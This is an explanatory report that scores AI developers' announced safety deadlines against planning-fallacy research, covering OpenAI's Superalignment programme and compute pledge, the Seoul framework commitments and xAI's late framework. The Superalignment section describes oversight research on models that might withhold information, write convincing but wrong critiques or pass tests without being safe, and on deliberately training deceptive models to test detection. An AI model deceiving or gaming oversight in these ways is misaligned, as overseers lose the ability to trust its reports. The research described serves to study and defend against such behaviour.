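# Planning fallacy in AI developers' announced safety plans and deadlines

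## The planning fallacy and how to score a promised date

AI developers often announce safety work before they have done it, and they often give a date for finishing it. The work may be a research programme, a policy for handling dangerous models or a safeguard in a product. How much weight does the date deserve? Psychologists have studied a more general form of this question for decades by comparing when people predict they will finish a task with when they actually finish.

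The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own task will take less time than similar tasks have taken, even when one knows how long those took. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named it in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Department of Defense, though later work usually cites the 1979 journal version. They observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missing schedules, and that people often make this error even when they are penalized for it. A late project is an example of the fallacy only if the planner had a record of similar projects to learn from and predicted a better result than that record supported.

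Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to the kind of information planners use. Planners who take the inside view predict from the details of the plan, such as its steps, staff and foreseeable difficulties, while those who take the outside view predict from how similar plans turned out. (The 1977 report uses the terms "internal" and "external approach"; Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, use "inside view".) A safety team taking the inside view would add up the weeks needed to build, test and launch a filter, whereas a team taking the outside view would check how long its last few filters took.

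The inside view goes wrong partly because many small risks can combine into a large one. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If a project faces ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Planners who sense the danger often add a margin, but Kahneman and Tversky warned that the padded estimate tends to stay too close to the first one. Their remedy was to start from the results of a comparable group of past projects, a method now called reference-class forecasting.

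### What happens when people predict their own work

The classic experimental evidence comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), which reports five studies with university students. In the first, an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students in the final semester of an honours thesis course. Each student gave a best estimate of their submission date, then the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each student actually submitted.

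On average, the students expected to finish in 33.9 days but took 55.5. Only 29.7% submitted by their best estimate. Their worst-case estimates averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met even those, although the average gap between worst case and reality was too small to be statistically significant. These averages understate the delay because they exclude four students who had still not submitted when the researchers closed their records two semesters later. If two semesters is roughly 240 days, counting the four at that minimum would raise the average completion time from 55.5 days to about 75.

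Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A date can therefore be a good guide to which of two projects will finish first, even if it doesn't reliably predict when either will finish.

The students seem to have believed their predictions, rather than naming early dates to look diligent. In Buehler and colleagues' second study, 104 students named tasks they meant to complete within a week. Half of them knew that the researchers would check their accuracy, and their predictions were just as optimistic as the others'. On average, the students were 74% sure of their dates for academic tasks, and they finished 37% of those tasks in time. These results are much weaker evidence about the sincerity of a company, which may gain from announcing a date it does not expect to meet (strategic misrepresentation).

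In the third study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71% of their remarks concerned their plans for the project, 3% concerned possible obstacles and 7% concerned past experience. Most of the remarks about past experience were about successes.

In the fourth study, recalling past assignments made students' predictions more realistic only when they also had to apply that record to the current one. The 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and their predictions were no more realistic than the first group's. A third group also had to work out what finishing date their usual habits implied for this assignment, and write a plausible story in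 which they finished on that date. On average, they predicted they would finish in 7.0 days and finished in 7.0 days. Sixty per cent of them finished by their predicted time, compared with 29% of the first group.

The outside view can remove a bias from a set of predictions without making the individual predictions more accurate. The third group's individual predictions still missed by about two days, as much as everyone else's, so the exercise had only balanced the optimistic errors with pessimistic ones. If these students had relied fully on their remembered habits, they would have predicted dates that were much too late.

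Students who finished late also tended to attribute the delay to temporary causes specific to that assignment. Such explanations may be true, but they make it easy to ignore the delay when making the next forecast. A company's reasons for a delay may have the same effect.

Outsiders err in the other direction. In the fifth study, other students predicted when participants in the fourth study would finish. These observers paid much more attention to the participants' past record and possible obstacles, but their predictions were on average 1.7 days too late, while the participants' own were 1.3 days too early. The observers were no more accurate than the participants. A critic who assumes that every AI developer will be late may be making the observers' mistake, so promises kept early or on time need to be counted as carefully as broken ones.

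It is unclear how far results from students working alone carry over to a company with hundreds of staff. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long power-station overhauls would take, and *Backward planning*, a later journal article, lists findings of the same bias for personal, academic and work-related tasks. But the bias isn't universal. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports no significant overall gap between predicted and actual times for people working without AI assistance, and on the easy versions of its tasks they overestimated how long they would need. Whether AI developers' safety promises run late has to be checked against their record.

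### Recording and scoring a promise

The scoring rule starts with four entries: the first date the developer announced, the scope it promised, the date it delivered and any revisions in between. It measures slippage from the first date, because otherwise any project could count as on time by announcing its delays in advance. For example, the builders of the Channel tunnel first predicted that trains would run in June 1993 and later moved the date to May 1994. A train in May 1994 would be on time by the revised date but eleven months late by the original one.

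Each promise then gets a code.

| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Early | The developer delivers before the promised day or period |
| On time | The developer delivers on the promised day, or within the promised month or quarter |
| Late | The developer delivers afterwards, or the date has passed without delivery |
| Reduced in scope | The developer delivers less than it first promised, whatever the date |
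| Abandoned | The developer drops the work or withdraws the promise |
| Pending | The date or triggering event has not yet arrived |

A plan can be coded as "reduced in scope" in addition to its code for time. The Sydney Opera House was both late and reduced. In 1957, planners expected to complete it in early 1963, but it opened in 1973 in a scaled-down version. It also matters to keep dropped and rescheduled plans in the count, because a tally of finished tasks would miss both postponements and abandoned tasks. *How do people plan digitally* (2026) includes both by tracing 24,265 tasks, entered by 957 users of a planning app, through rescheduling to completion or abandonment.

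For delivered promises, the overrun ratio measures the size of the slip:

overrun ratio = (time from announcement to delivery) ÷ (time from announcement to promised date)

A ratio of 1 means the work finished on time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as promised. For the theses, the ratio is 55.5 ÷ 33.9, or 1.64. The ratios calculated from the other studies' averages vary.

| Task in Buehler and colleagues | Days predicted | Days taken | Overrun ratio | Finished by predicted time |
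|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.64 | 29.7% |
| Thesis, worst case | 48.6 | 55.5 | 1.14 | 48.7% |
| Academic tasks planned for the week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.84 | 37.1% |
| Other tasks planned for the week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.84 | 42.5% |
| School project, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.18 | 43.6% |
| Computer assignment, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.24 | 29.3% |
| Computer assignment, past linked to task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.00 | 60.0% |

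Dividing the actual time by the promised time makes projects of different lengths comparable. In 1871 Canada promised British Columbia a railway to the west coast within ten years, and finished it in fourteen. The railway was four years late, but its ratio of 1.4 is lower than the ratio for theses that were three weeks late. Kahneman and Tversky recommended this kind of measure for new technologies because projects too different to compare by absolute cost may still be comparable by percentage overrun.

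The ratio can make a short delay look serious. A feature promised in one week and delivered two weeks late scores 3, even though the delay may have harmed nobody, so the number of days late belongs beside the ratio. The ratio also depends on when timing starts. In the thesis study, timing began with the telephone survey, when the students were already well into their projects, and a company may also announce a feature when most of the work is done. If the date has passed without delivery, the outcome is censored, meaning that only a minimum ratio is available, and it grows every day.

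### Calendar dates, triggering events and goals

The ratio works well for promises with calendar deadlines, which fall on a stated date. Other promises have conditional deadlines, which fall due when an event occurs, such as the release of a model or a test result showing that it has reached a set capability level.

Conditional deadlines are common in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they then apply. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

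OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Magic committed to building detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deploys frontier coding models. Neither promise names a date, so scoring promises like these means checking whether the safeguard or test came before deployment and, if it came after, by how many days.

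A conditional deadline is attractive for safety because if the safeguard is late, the developer holds the model back and nobody faces the risk in the meantime. But the developer usually controls the event that triggers the deadline. It picks the release date and generally runs the tests that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can also rewrite the policy, since all twelve frameworks provide for updates. Scorers should therefore use the wording in force when the developer made the promise and record any later change as a revision.

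Promises also differ in how binding they are. METR describes the passages on halting deployment as commitments and those on internal and external oversight as intentions, and xAI's policy refers to procedures that the company "may utilize". Whether a company breaks its word by missing a commitment or forecasts poorly by missing a goal, the miss affects how far its next date can be trusted, so both kinds of miss receive a code, with a note of which kind it was.

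The second student study suggests why the firmness of a date might matter. Sixty-two of the students had an external deadline for their academic task, on average 12.9 days away. On average, they predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days and finished in 11.0, which is 1.86 times their prediction and 0.85 times the time allowed. Four in five met the deadline, but fewer than two in five finished by the date they had predicted. It's often unclear whether a company has published its honest forecast or a later date with room to spare. Companies may also be more likely to meet a date that a government or a court can enforce, as the students were with their deadlines, though a study of coursework is weak evidence for that.

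### Why famous failures are a poor sample

The opera house and the railway illustrate the planning fallacy well, but they are poor evidence because people remember them for going wrong. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* raises the same doubt about whether one can draw any general conclusions from the large literature on troubled projects.

In 1994 the Standish Group, a consultancy, published its CHAOS report, which put the average cost overrun of troubled software projects at 189%. Governments and researchers quoted the figure for years. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken compared it with three earlier surveys, whose averages were 33% or 34%. The CHAOS figure left out successful projects, but those were only 16% of the total, too few to explain the gap. A likelier reason is that the Standish Group, by its own account, had asked a sample of IT executives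 "to share failure stories". Jørgensen and Moløkken said they could not prove bias, because the firm would not release details of how it had chosen the projects.

The firm's definitions were also loose. Its publications sometimes described the result as an overrun of 189% and sometimes as a cost of 189% of the estimate, which is an overrun of 89%. Jørgensen and Moløkken also found no sign of a category for projects that came in under budget, so the survey may have counted these as on target. *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) applied the firm's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and concluded that the resulting figures did not reflect what had happened in those projects. An inflated average can also excuse bad work. One project report described a 146% overrun as not that bad because it was lower than the industry's 189%.

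Anyone who collects AI safety promises from news coverage can make the same mistake, because a missed deadline is more newsworthy than one that was met. The cases compared here had to meet three conditions, none of which depends on whether the promise was kept. The developer made the promise in public, the promise had a date or trigger that an outsider can check, and there is public evidence of the outcome. The comparison covers six cases or groups of cases: OpenAI's Superalignment research programme, the safety frameworks that companies promised to governments at a summit in Seoul, Anthropic's safeguards tied to model capabilities, the reports and tests due when a model is released, Anthropic's dated safety goals for 2026, and OpenAI's promised safeguards for users and creators.

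These conditions exclude vague promises and those that a company let lapse without anyone noticing, which probably makes the record look better than it was. Press attention to broken promises has the opposite effect. Because there are so few developers, and several promises come from the same two companies, the counts can't be read as a failure rate for the industry.

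## OpenAI's four-year Superalignment programme

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a four-year research programme called Superalignment. Its aim was to align superintelligence, which means making AI systems much smarter than any human do what people intend. Developers align today's chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, argued that this method would fail for superintelligence because people could not reliably judge what such a system was doing. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

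Leike and Sutskever would lead a new team that aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" by July 2027. OpenAI also pledged 20% of the compute (the processing power of its chips) it had secured by the announcement date. The two leaders called the goal incredibly ambitious and said they were not guaranteed to succeed. They would count the problem as solved only if they had enough evidence to convince other researchers in machine learning and AI safety.

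### The research plan

The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run many copies of it to work on aligning a superintelligence. Leike explained the plan a few weeks later on Filan's podcast, in the episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He expected AI to take over the team's work one type of task at a time, and he wanted it to reach 99% or 99.9% of tasks. If people do only 1% of the work, the same staff can support about 100 times as much research.

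The plan had three steps, beginning with a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge. The team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. For example, a person checking code may overlook a bug, but can usually confirm it once an AI assistant points it out. The person and the assistant can then supervise a more capable model, which can become the next assistant. The approach relies on Leike's assumption that judging alignment research is easier than producing it.

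Leike also described a way to measure whether the assistant was withholding information. Researchers insert subtle flaws into good answers. They train one version of the model to distinguish the flawed answers from good ones, and have another version write critiques. If the trained detector catches many flaws that the critiques omit, the model has information that is missing from its critiques.

Filan objected that the process might go wrong without anyone noticing. If people reward critiques that sound right, the assistant may learn to write convincing critiques instead of correct ones, and each round of training would build on the error. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things the team had to figure out. He proposed deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether the oversight caught it.

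Some tasks would remain too hard for people to judge even with help. For those, the team wanted to learn how training a model on problems people can check affects its behaviour on problems they can't.

The next step was validation, which meant checking whether the trained system was trustworthy or only appeared to be. The team planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and to look for signs of problems in the model's internal computations. Leike wanted to keep these checks out of the training process, because a model trained to pass a test may pass it without being safe.

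Finally, the team would test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods detected them. To keep this safe, the models would pursue harmless goals, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase.

Even if all three steps worked, the team would have only an automated researcher it could trust. That system would then have to align a more capable successor, which would align the next, and so on up to superintelligence. Leike said he didn't know what the final solution would look like and didn't think anyone else did.

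### Where the four years came from

Leike told Filan that the team chose four years because the goal would be ambitious but feel achievable, and the results would arrive in time to be useful if AI advanced quickly. Neither reason is a forecast of how long the work would take. The team had little basis for an outside view, since nobody had aligned a superintelligence, but it could have looked at how long other open research problems had taken to solve.

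When Filan asked for milestones, Leike worked backwards from the end date. The team would want to have mostly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026. It would need to know by mid-2025 which techniques could make that system trustworthy, so that most of the remaining work was engineering. That left about two years for all the open research questions.

Leike said that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was not good enough to help much with alignment research, and that the project might take longer if later models were no better. He considered this a good reason for delay, because slower progress in AI would also make the problem less urgent. If the models were ready and the team still missed its goal, he said, "we have to tell the public".

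### Ten months of work

The team lasted less than a year. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him after the staff rebelled. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that Sutskever never returned to work and played no further part in directing the team. Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. On 17 May, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, news broke that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold the team's work into its wider research. OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained on the team.

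The team's best-known result from this period is a December 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, which addressed part of the plan's first step. Humans overseeing a superintelligence would be weak supervisors of a strong system. No superintelligence existed to experiment on, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2, released in 2019, to do a task, used it to label new examples, and then trained the far stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the incorrect ones.

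GPT-4 outperformed the small model that supervised it, so it was not simply imitating its supervisor. On language tasks, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 once the researchers changed the training to let it give confident answers that differed from the supervisor's labels. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, and GPT-4 scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels, GPT-4 has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or half of the gap.

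The method worked less well for training the models that score a chatbot's answers, a task closer to how developers align real products. A small model's mistakes may also be easier to overcome than those a human would make when judging a superintelligence. The experiment was a promising start on part of one step, but it did not test whether the whole plan could be finished by 2027.

Leike wrote that he resigned because he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. Kahn reported that they described an approach with more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theoretical work for future ones. In a 2026 interview with the *New Yorker*, Altman explained the departure of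 so many safety researchers by saying that his "vibes" didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

### What the 20% covered

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023). OpenAI's wording didn't specify how the compute would be spread over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

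The difference is large. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A chip-year is one chip running for one year.

| Reading of the promise | Chips in each of years 1 to 3 | Chips in year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5% a year for four years | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1% a year, then the rest | 100 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

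The "20% each year" reading gives four times as much compute as either of the other two. Those two give the same total, but under the last one OpenAI could provide the team with almost no compute for three years and still keep its promise.

The phrase "secured to date" also limited the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. This limit was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post, for instance, reported that the effort would take up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. If OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023 and later had 40,000, the 2,000 promised chips would have fallen from 20% of the total to 5%.

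Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but these people said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Most of them said the problem grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, but one said it had existed from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

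The *New Yorker* reported on the shortfall in April 2026, in an article that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to drop the matter, saying the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

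In the example above, 1% to 2% would be 100 to 200 chips. That is at most a tenth of what "20% each year" implies and two-fifths of what "5% a year" implies, but it matches the first years of the last reading. If the *New Yorker*'s sources meant a share of OpenAI's growing total, the team had somewhat more. The two articles may also share some sources, most of them anonymous. Still, Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate hearing under his own name that the team's leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

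In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what share it was dedicating. OpenAI replied that it would uphold the commitment over several years. Altman wrote on 1 August, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" rather than for one team. Neither he nor the company said how much computing power OpenAI had devoted to safety so far.

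The original wording supports part of this defence. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI pledged the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. Leike drew the same distinction when he spoke to Filan, first saying the compute was for "this effort", then correcting himself to "the effort of aligning superintelligence".

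But safety in general is much broader than aligning superintelligence. The announcement described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on making ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse and bias. If that existing work now counts towards the 20%, OpenAI can meet the pledge partly with work it was already doing.

### Scoring the programme

The research goal counts as abandoned because OpenAI broke up the team that was to do the work after 317 of the 1,461 days (22% of the term), and the company's main statements on alignment in 2026 do not repeat the 2027 goal. The goal is not late, since the four years run until July 2027, and one could argue that it is still pending because OpenAI continues to do alignment research. It has no overrun ratio because OpenAI delivered nothing that could count as the promised solution.

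The Superalignment programme is poor evidence of the planning fallacy. Nobody knows whether the team would have met its deadline with the staff and compute it expected, so its failure to finish doesn't show that four years was too optimistic.

The evidence against OpenAI is stronger on its compute promise. The promise is classed as "reduced in scope" because OpenAI later widened the purpose of the 20%. Its timing is still classed as pending because OpenAI could in principle supply the full amount by July 2027, though outsiders could not confirm this without figures that the company has not given.

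The promise may also have been strategic misrepresentation. Leike told the *New Yorker* that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", so the announcement benefited OpenAI whether or not the team received the compute. Murati's reported remark suggests that at least one executive came to think the promise was unrealistic. It doesn't show what Altman and others believed in July 2023. They may have meant the promise sincerely and then found that products needed the chips.

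### What replaced it

OpenAI has spread the work across several teams. *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, invites applications to its Alignment and Safety Systems teams. In July 2026 the company placed its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

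OpenAI has kept the central idea of Superalignment. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) lists building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" among the company's priorities. Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, but he gave no date for solving it.

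OpenAI has also made some of its plans depend on evidence of safety. In August 2026 it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned, according to its statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research but did not specify an amount. The 20% figure in the statement is an estimate of the compute needed to monitor models, as a share of the compute used to run them, and is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside organisations would begin examining its alignment work and safeguards from inside the company.

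None of these plans sets a new deadline for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's March 2028 date for the automated AI researcher, reported by Fortune (2026), is a deadline for building the system, not for making it safe.

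## Safety frameworks promised to governments at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish, by a certain date, a policy on how they test their AI models and when they would hold one back. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google and Meta among them, along with Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Any AI company can write such a policy, so this promise is a fairer test of whether developers keep to a schedule than a promise to align a superintelligence, which nobody knows how to do.

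The companies were to publish their frameworks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), so the companies had 265 days. On 7 February, three days before the deadline, MLex (2025) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI had also joined.

### What a framework had to contain

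The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. Paragraph II, the most demanding, requires companies to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless they reduced it, to explain how they chose the thresholds, and to give specific examples. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

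Under paragraph I, companies assess risks before they deploy a model and, where appropriate, before and during training. Under paragraph III, they explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, including how they will secure unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it). Under paragraph IV, they explain what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

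In the remaining paragraphs, companies agree to keep improving their methods, to assign staff and resources to the work, and to tell the public how they are carrying it out, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They also agree to explain what part outsiders, such as governments and academics, play in checking them.

The only commitment with a deadline was to publish a framework. The others were ongoing, and whether companies followed their frameworks when they released models is separate from whether they published on time. All the commitments were voluntary, and a company could change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

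### Who published, and when

The dates come mainly from METR's list of frameworks. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, a March 2026 copy of the list, gives exact dates for Meta and Microsoft and the month for the three earliest publishers. The other dates are less certain. The web address of G42's file seems to contain an upload time of 6 February 2025, and the file name of Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* ends in "2-9". METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists companies in order of publication wherever their dates are known. If that order holds for the rest, Magic and Naver published before Meta, Cohere published between G42 and Microsoft, and Nvidia published last.

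The last two columns of the table use METR's March 2025 comparison of the frameworks. They cover the thresholds in paragraph II of the Seoul text and the promise to stop in paragraph IV, which are the easiest parts to check.

| Company | First framework | Against the 10 February 2025 deadline | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Before the promise | Yes | Development and deployment |
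| OpenAI | December 2023 | Before the promise | Yes | Development and deployment |
| Google | May 2024 | Before the promise | Yes | Development and deployment |
| Naver | Probably before 3 February 2025 | At least 7 days early | No | Deployment |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 7 days early | Yes | Development and deployment |
| G42 | Probably 6 February 2025 | 4 days early | Yes | Development and deployment |
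| Cohere | Probably 6 to 8 February 2025 | 2 to 4 days early | No | None |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 2 days early | Yes | Development and deployment |
| Amazon | About 9 February 2025 | About 1 day early | Yes | Deployment |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, fuller version 20 August 2025 | Fuller version 191 days late | Examples only, in the draft | None in the draft |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | Reduced in scope | – | – |
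| Samsung | Framework for AI on its devices | Reduced in scope | – | – |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None by December 2025 | At least 294 days late | – | – |
| Magic (joined 7 February 2025) | Probably before 3 February 2025 | Before the promise | Yes | Development |
| Nvidia (joined 7 February 2025) | By March 2025 | On time or up to 7 weeks late | No | None |
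| MiniMax, 01.AI (joined 7 February 2025) | None by December 2025 | At least 294 days late | – | – |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so their early dates are not evidence of whether they can meet a deadline, and they have no overrun ratio.

The other thirteen original signatories still had to write a framework. Six of them (46%) published one by the deadline: Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI published a draft, IBM and Samsung published something narrower, and the other four published nothing.

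METR leaves IBM and Samsung out of its count of frameworks. IBM described its existing governance practices but gave no policy for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI on its devices. Both companies might reply that the commitments apply only to frontier models, which the Seoul text defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that builds no such models has little to write about, but this was equally true when the two companies signed.

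Some of the frameworks that met the deadline also leave out required content. Of the six companies that published on time, only Meta, G42 and Microsoft include both thresholds and conditions for halting development and deployment. Cohere's framework has neither and concentrates on risks to its business customers, such as malware and insecure code. Cohere said it excluded nuclear and radiological weapons and AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control because it considered the research on these dangers too immature.

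The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, was harsher in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the sixteen original signatories. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, and it gave six an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B−. Meta was among the ten, although METR credits its framework with thresholds and both halting conditions. METR records whether an element is present, while the Midas Project also judged its quality and found the risk thresholds vague at every company. The grades are one campaigning group's opinion, but paragraph II does ask for thresholds clear enough to check.

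### The companies that published nothing

METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve that December. The six companies without a published framework were Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Inflection had published none even though its co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the Seoul press release that the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit.

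These outcomes are all censored. By the start of December 2025, the four original signatories in this group were 294 days late, an overrun ratio of at least 2.1. Any that had still not published by 5 December 2026 would be 663 days late, a ratio of 3.5. Some may have given a framework to the EU's AI Office in the meantime, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to do so, but that would not fulfil a promise to publish one.

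The ratio is useless for MiniMax and 01.AI. They joined three days before the deadline, so by December 2025 their ratio was already 99, even though their delay was the same as Mistral's. No company could have written a serious framework in three days, and Magic, which joined on the same day, probably had one already. MiniMax and 01.AI may not have thought the Paris date applied to them.

The planning fallacy is not a convincing explanation for these six companies, which seem more likely to have given the work low priority or never expected to do it. The four original signatories among them had almost nine months, and six other companies wrote and published a framework in the same time. Designing the tests behind a framework takes longer than writing it, but the Seoul text let companies publish first and improve their methods later.

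If a company never expected to publish its framework, its promise was strategic misrepresentation. Signing brought immediate good publicity, and the commitments had no penalty for failing to publish. Jimmy Pham of the Midas Project warned about companies "profiting from the reputational benefits" of promises they don't keep. But a benefit from signing isn't evidence of what a company intended, and there is no equivalent here of the remark attributed to Murati about OpenAI's compute pledge.

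### xAI's three-month plan

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed both the Seoul deadline and a later one that it set for itself. The draft framework from xAI (2025) contains the sentence "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." In May, Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported the Midas Project's finding that the company had missed its deadline of 10 May. The fuller framework, from xAI (2025), carries the date 20 August.

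The length of the delay is uncertain by only ten days, depending on when xAI published the draft. A deadline of 10 May implies publication on 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened, but the surviving file has 20 February in its name. The earlier date is more likely, because critics at the time counted the three months from 10 February, and xAI may have uploaded the file again later.

| Promise | Announced | Due | Delivered | Days late | Overrun ratio |
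|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update in three months, draft of 10 February | 10 February 2025 | 10 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 102 | 2.1 |
| Update in three months, draft of 20 February | 20 February 2025 | 20 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 92 | 2.0 |
| Seoul framework | 21 May 2024 | 10 February 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 191 | 1.7 |

The last row applies if the draft was too incomplete to count as a framework, in which case the three-month plan was only a revision of the Seoul date. There is a good case for this, because the draft covered only "future models not currently in development" and so did not apply to any model that xAI was then selling or building. Its thresholds were also placeholders. The entry for a test of practical virology skills, for example, was "X% (e.g. 15%)", and xAI said it intended to set the real numbers in a future version. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing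 the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the Midas Project's tracking, also measures the delay from the Seoul deadline and puts it at six months.

The August version applied to xAI's models generally and set two concrete thresholds for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers under pressure to lie.

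But xAI had also dropped parts of its February draft. The draft's example thresholds capped a model's scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, whereas the new biology and chemistry threshold concerns only which questions the model will answer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. The August framework has no threshold for hacking. xAI explained that outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic cyberattacks, so it was relying on training them to refuse criminal requests. The draft's numbers were only examples, so removing them doesn't break a firm promise. But xAI had intended to set its thresholds in a later version, and in August it still planned to add more, this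 time without giving a date.

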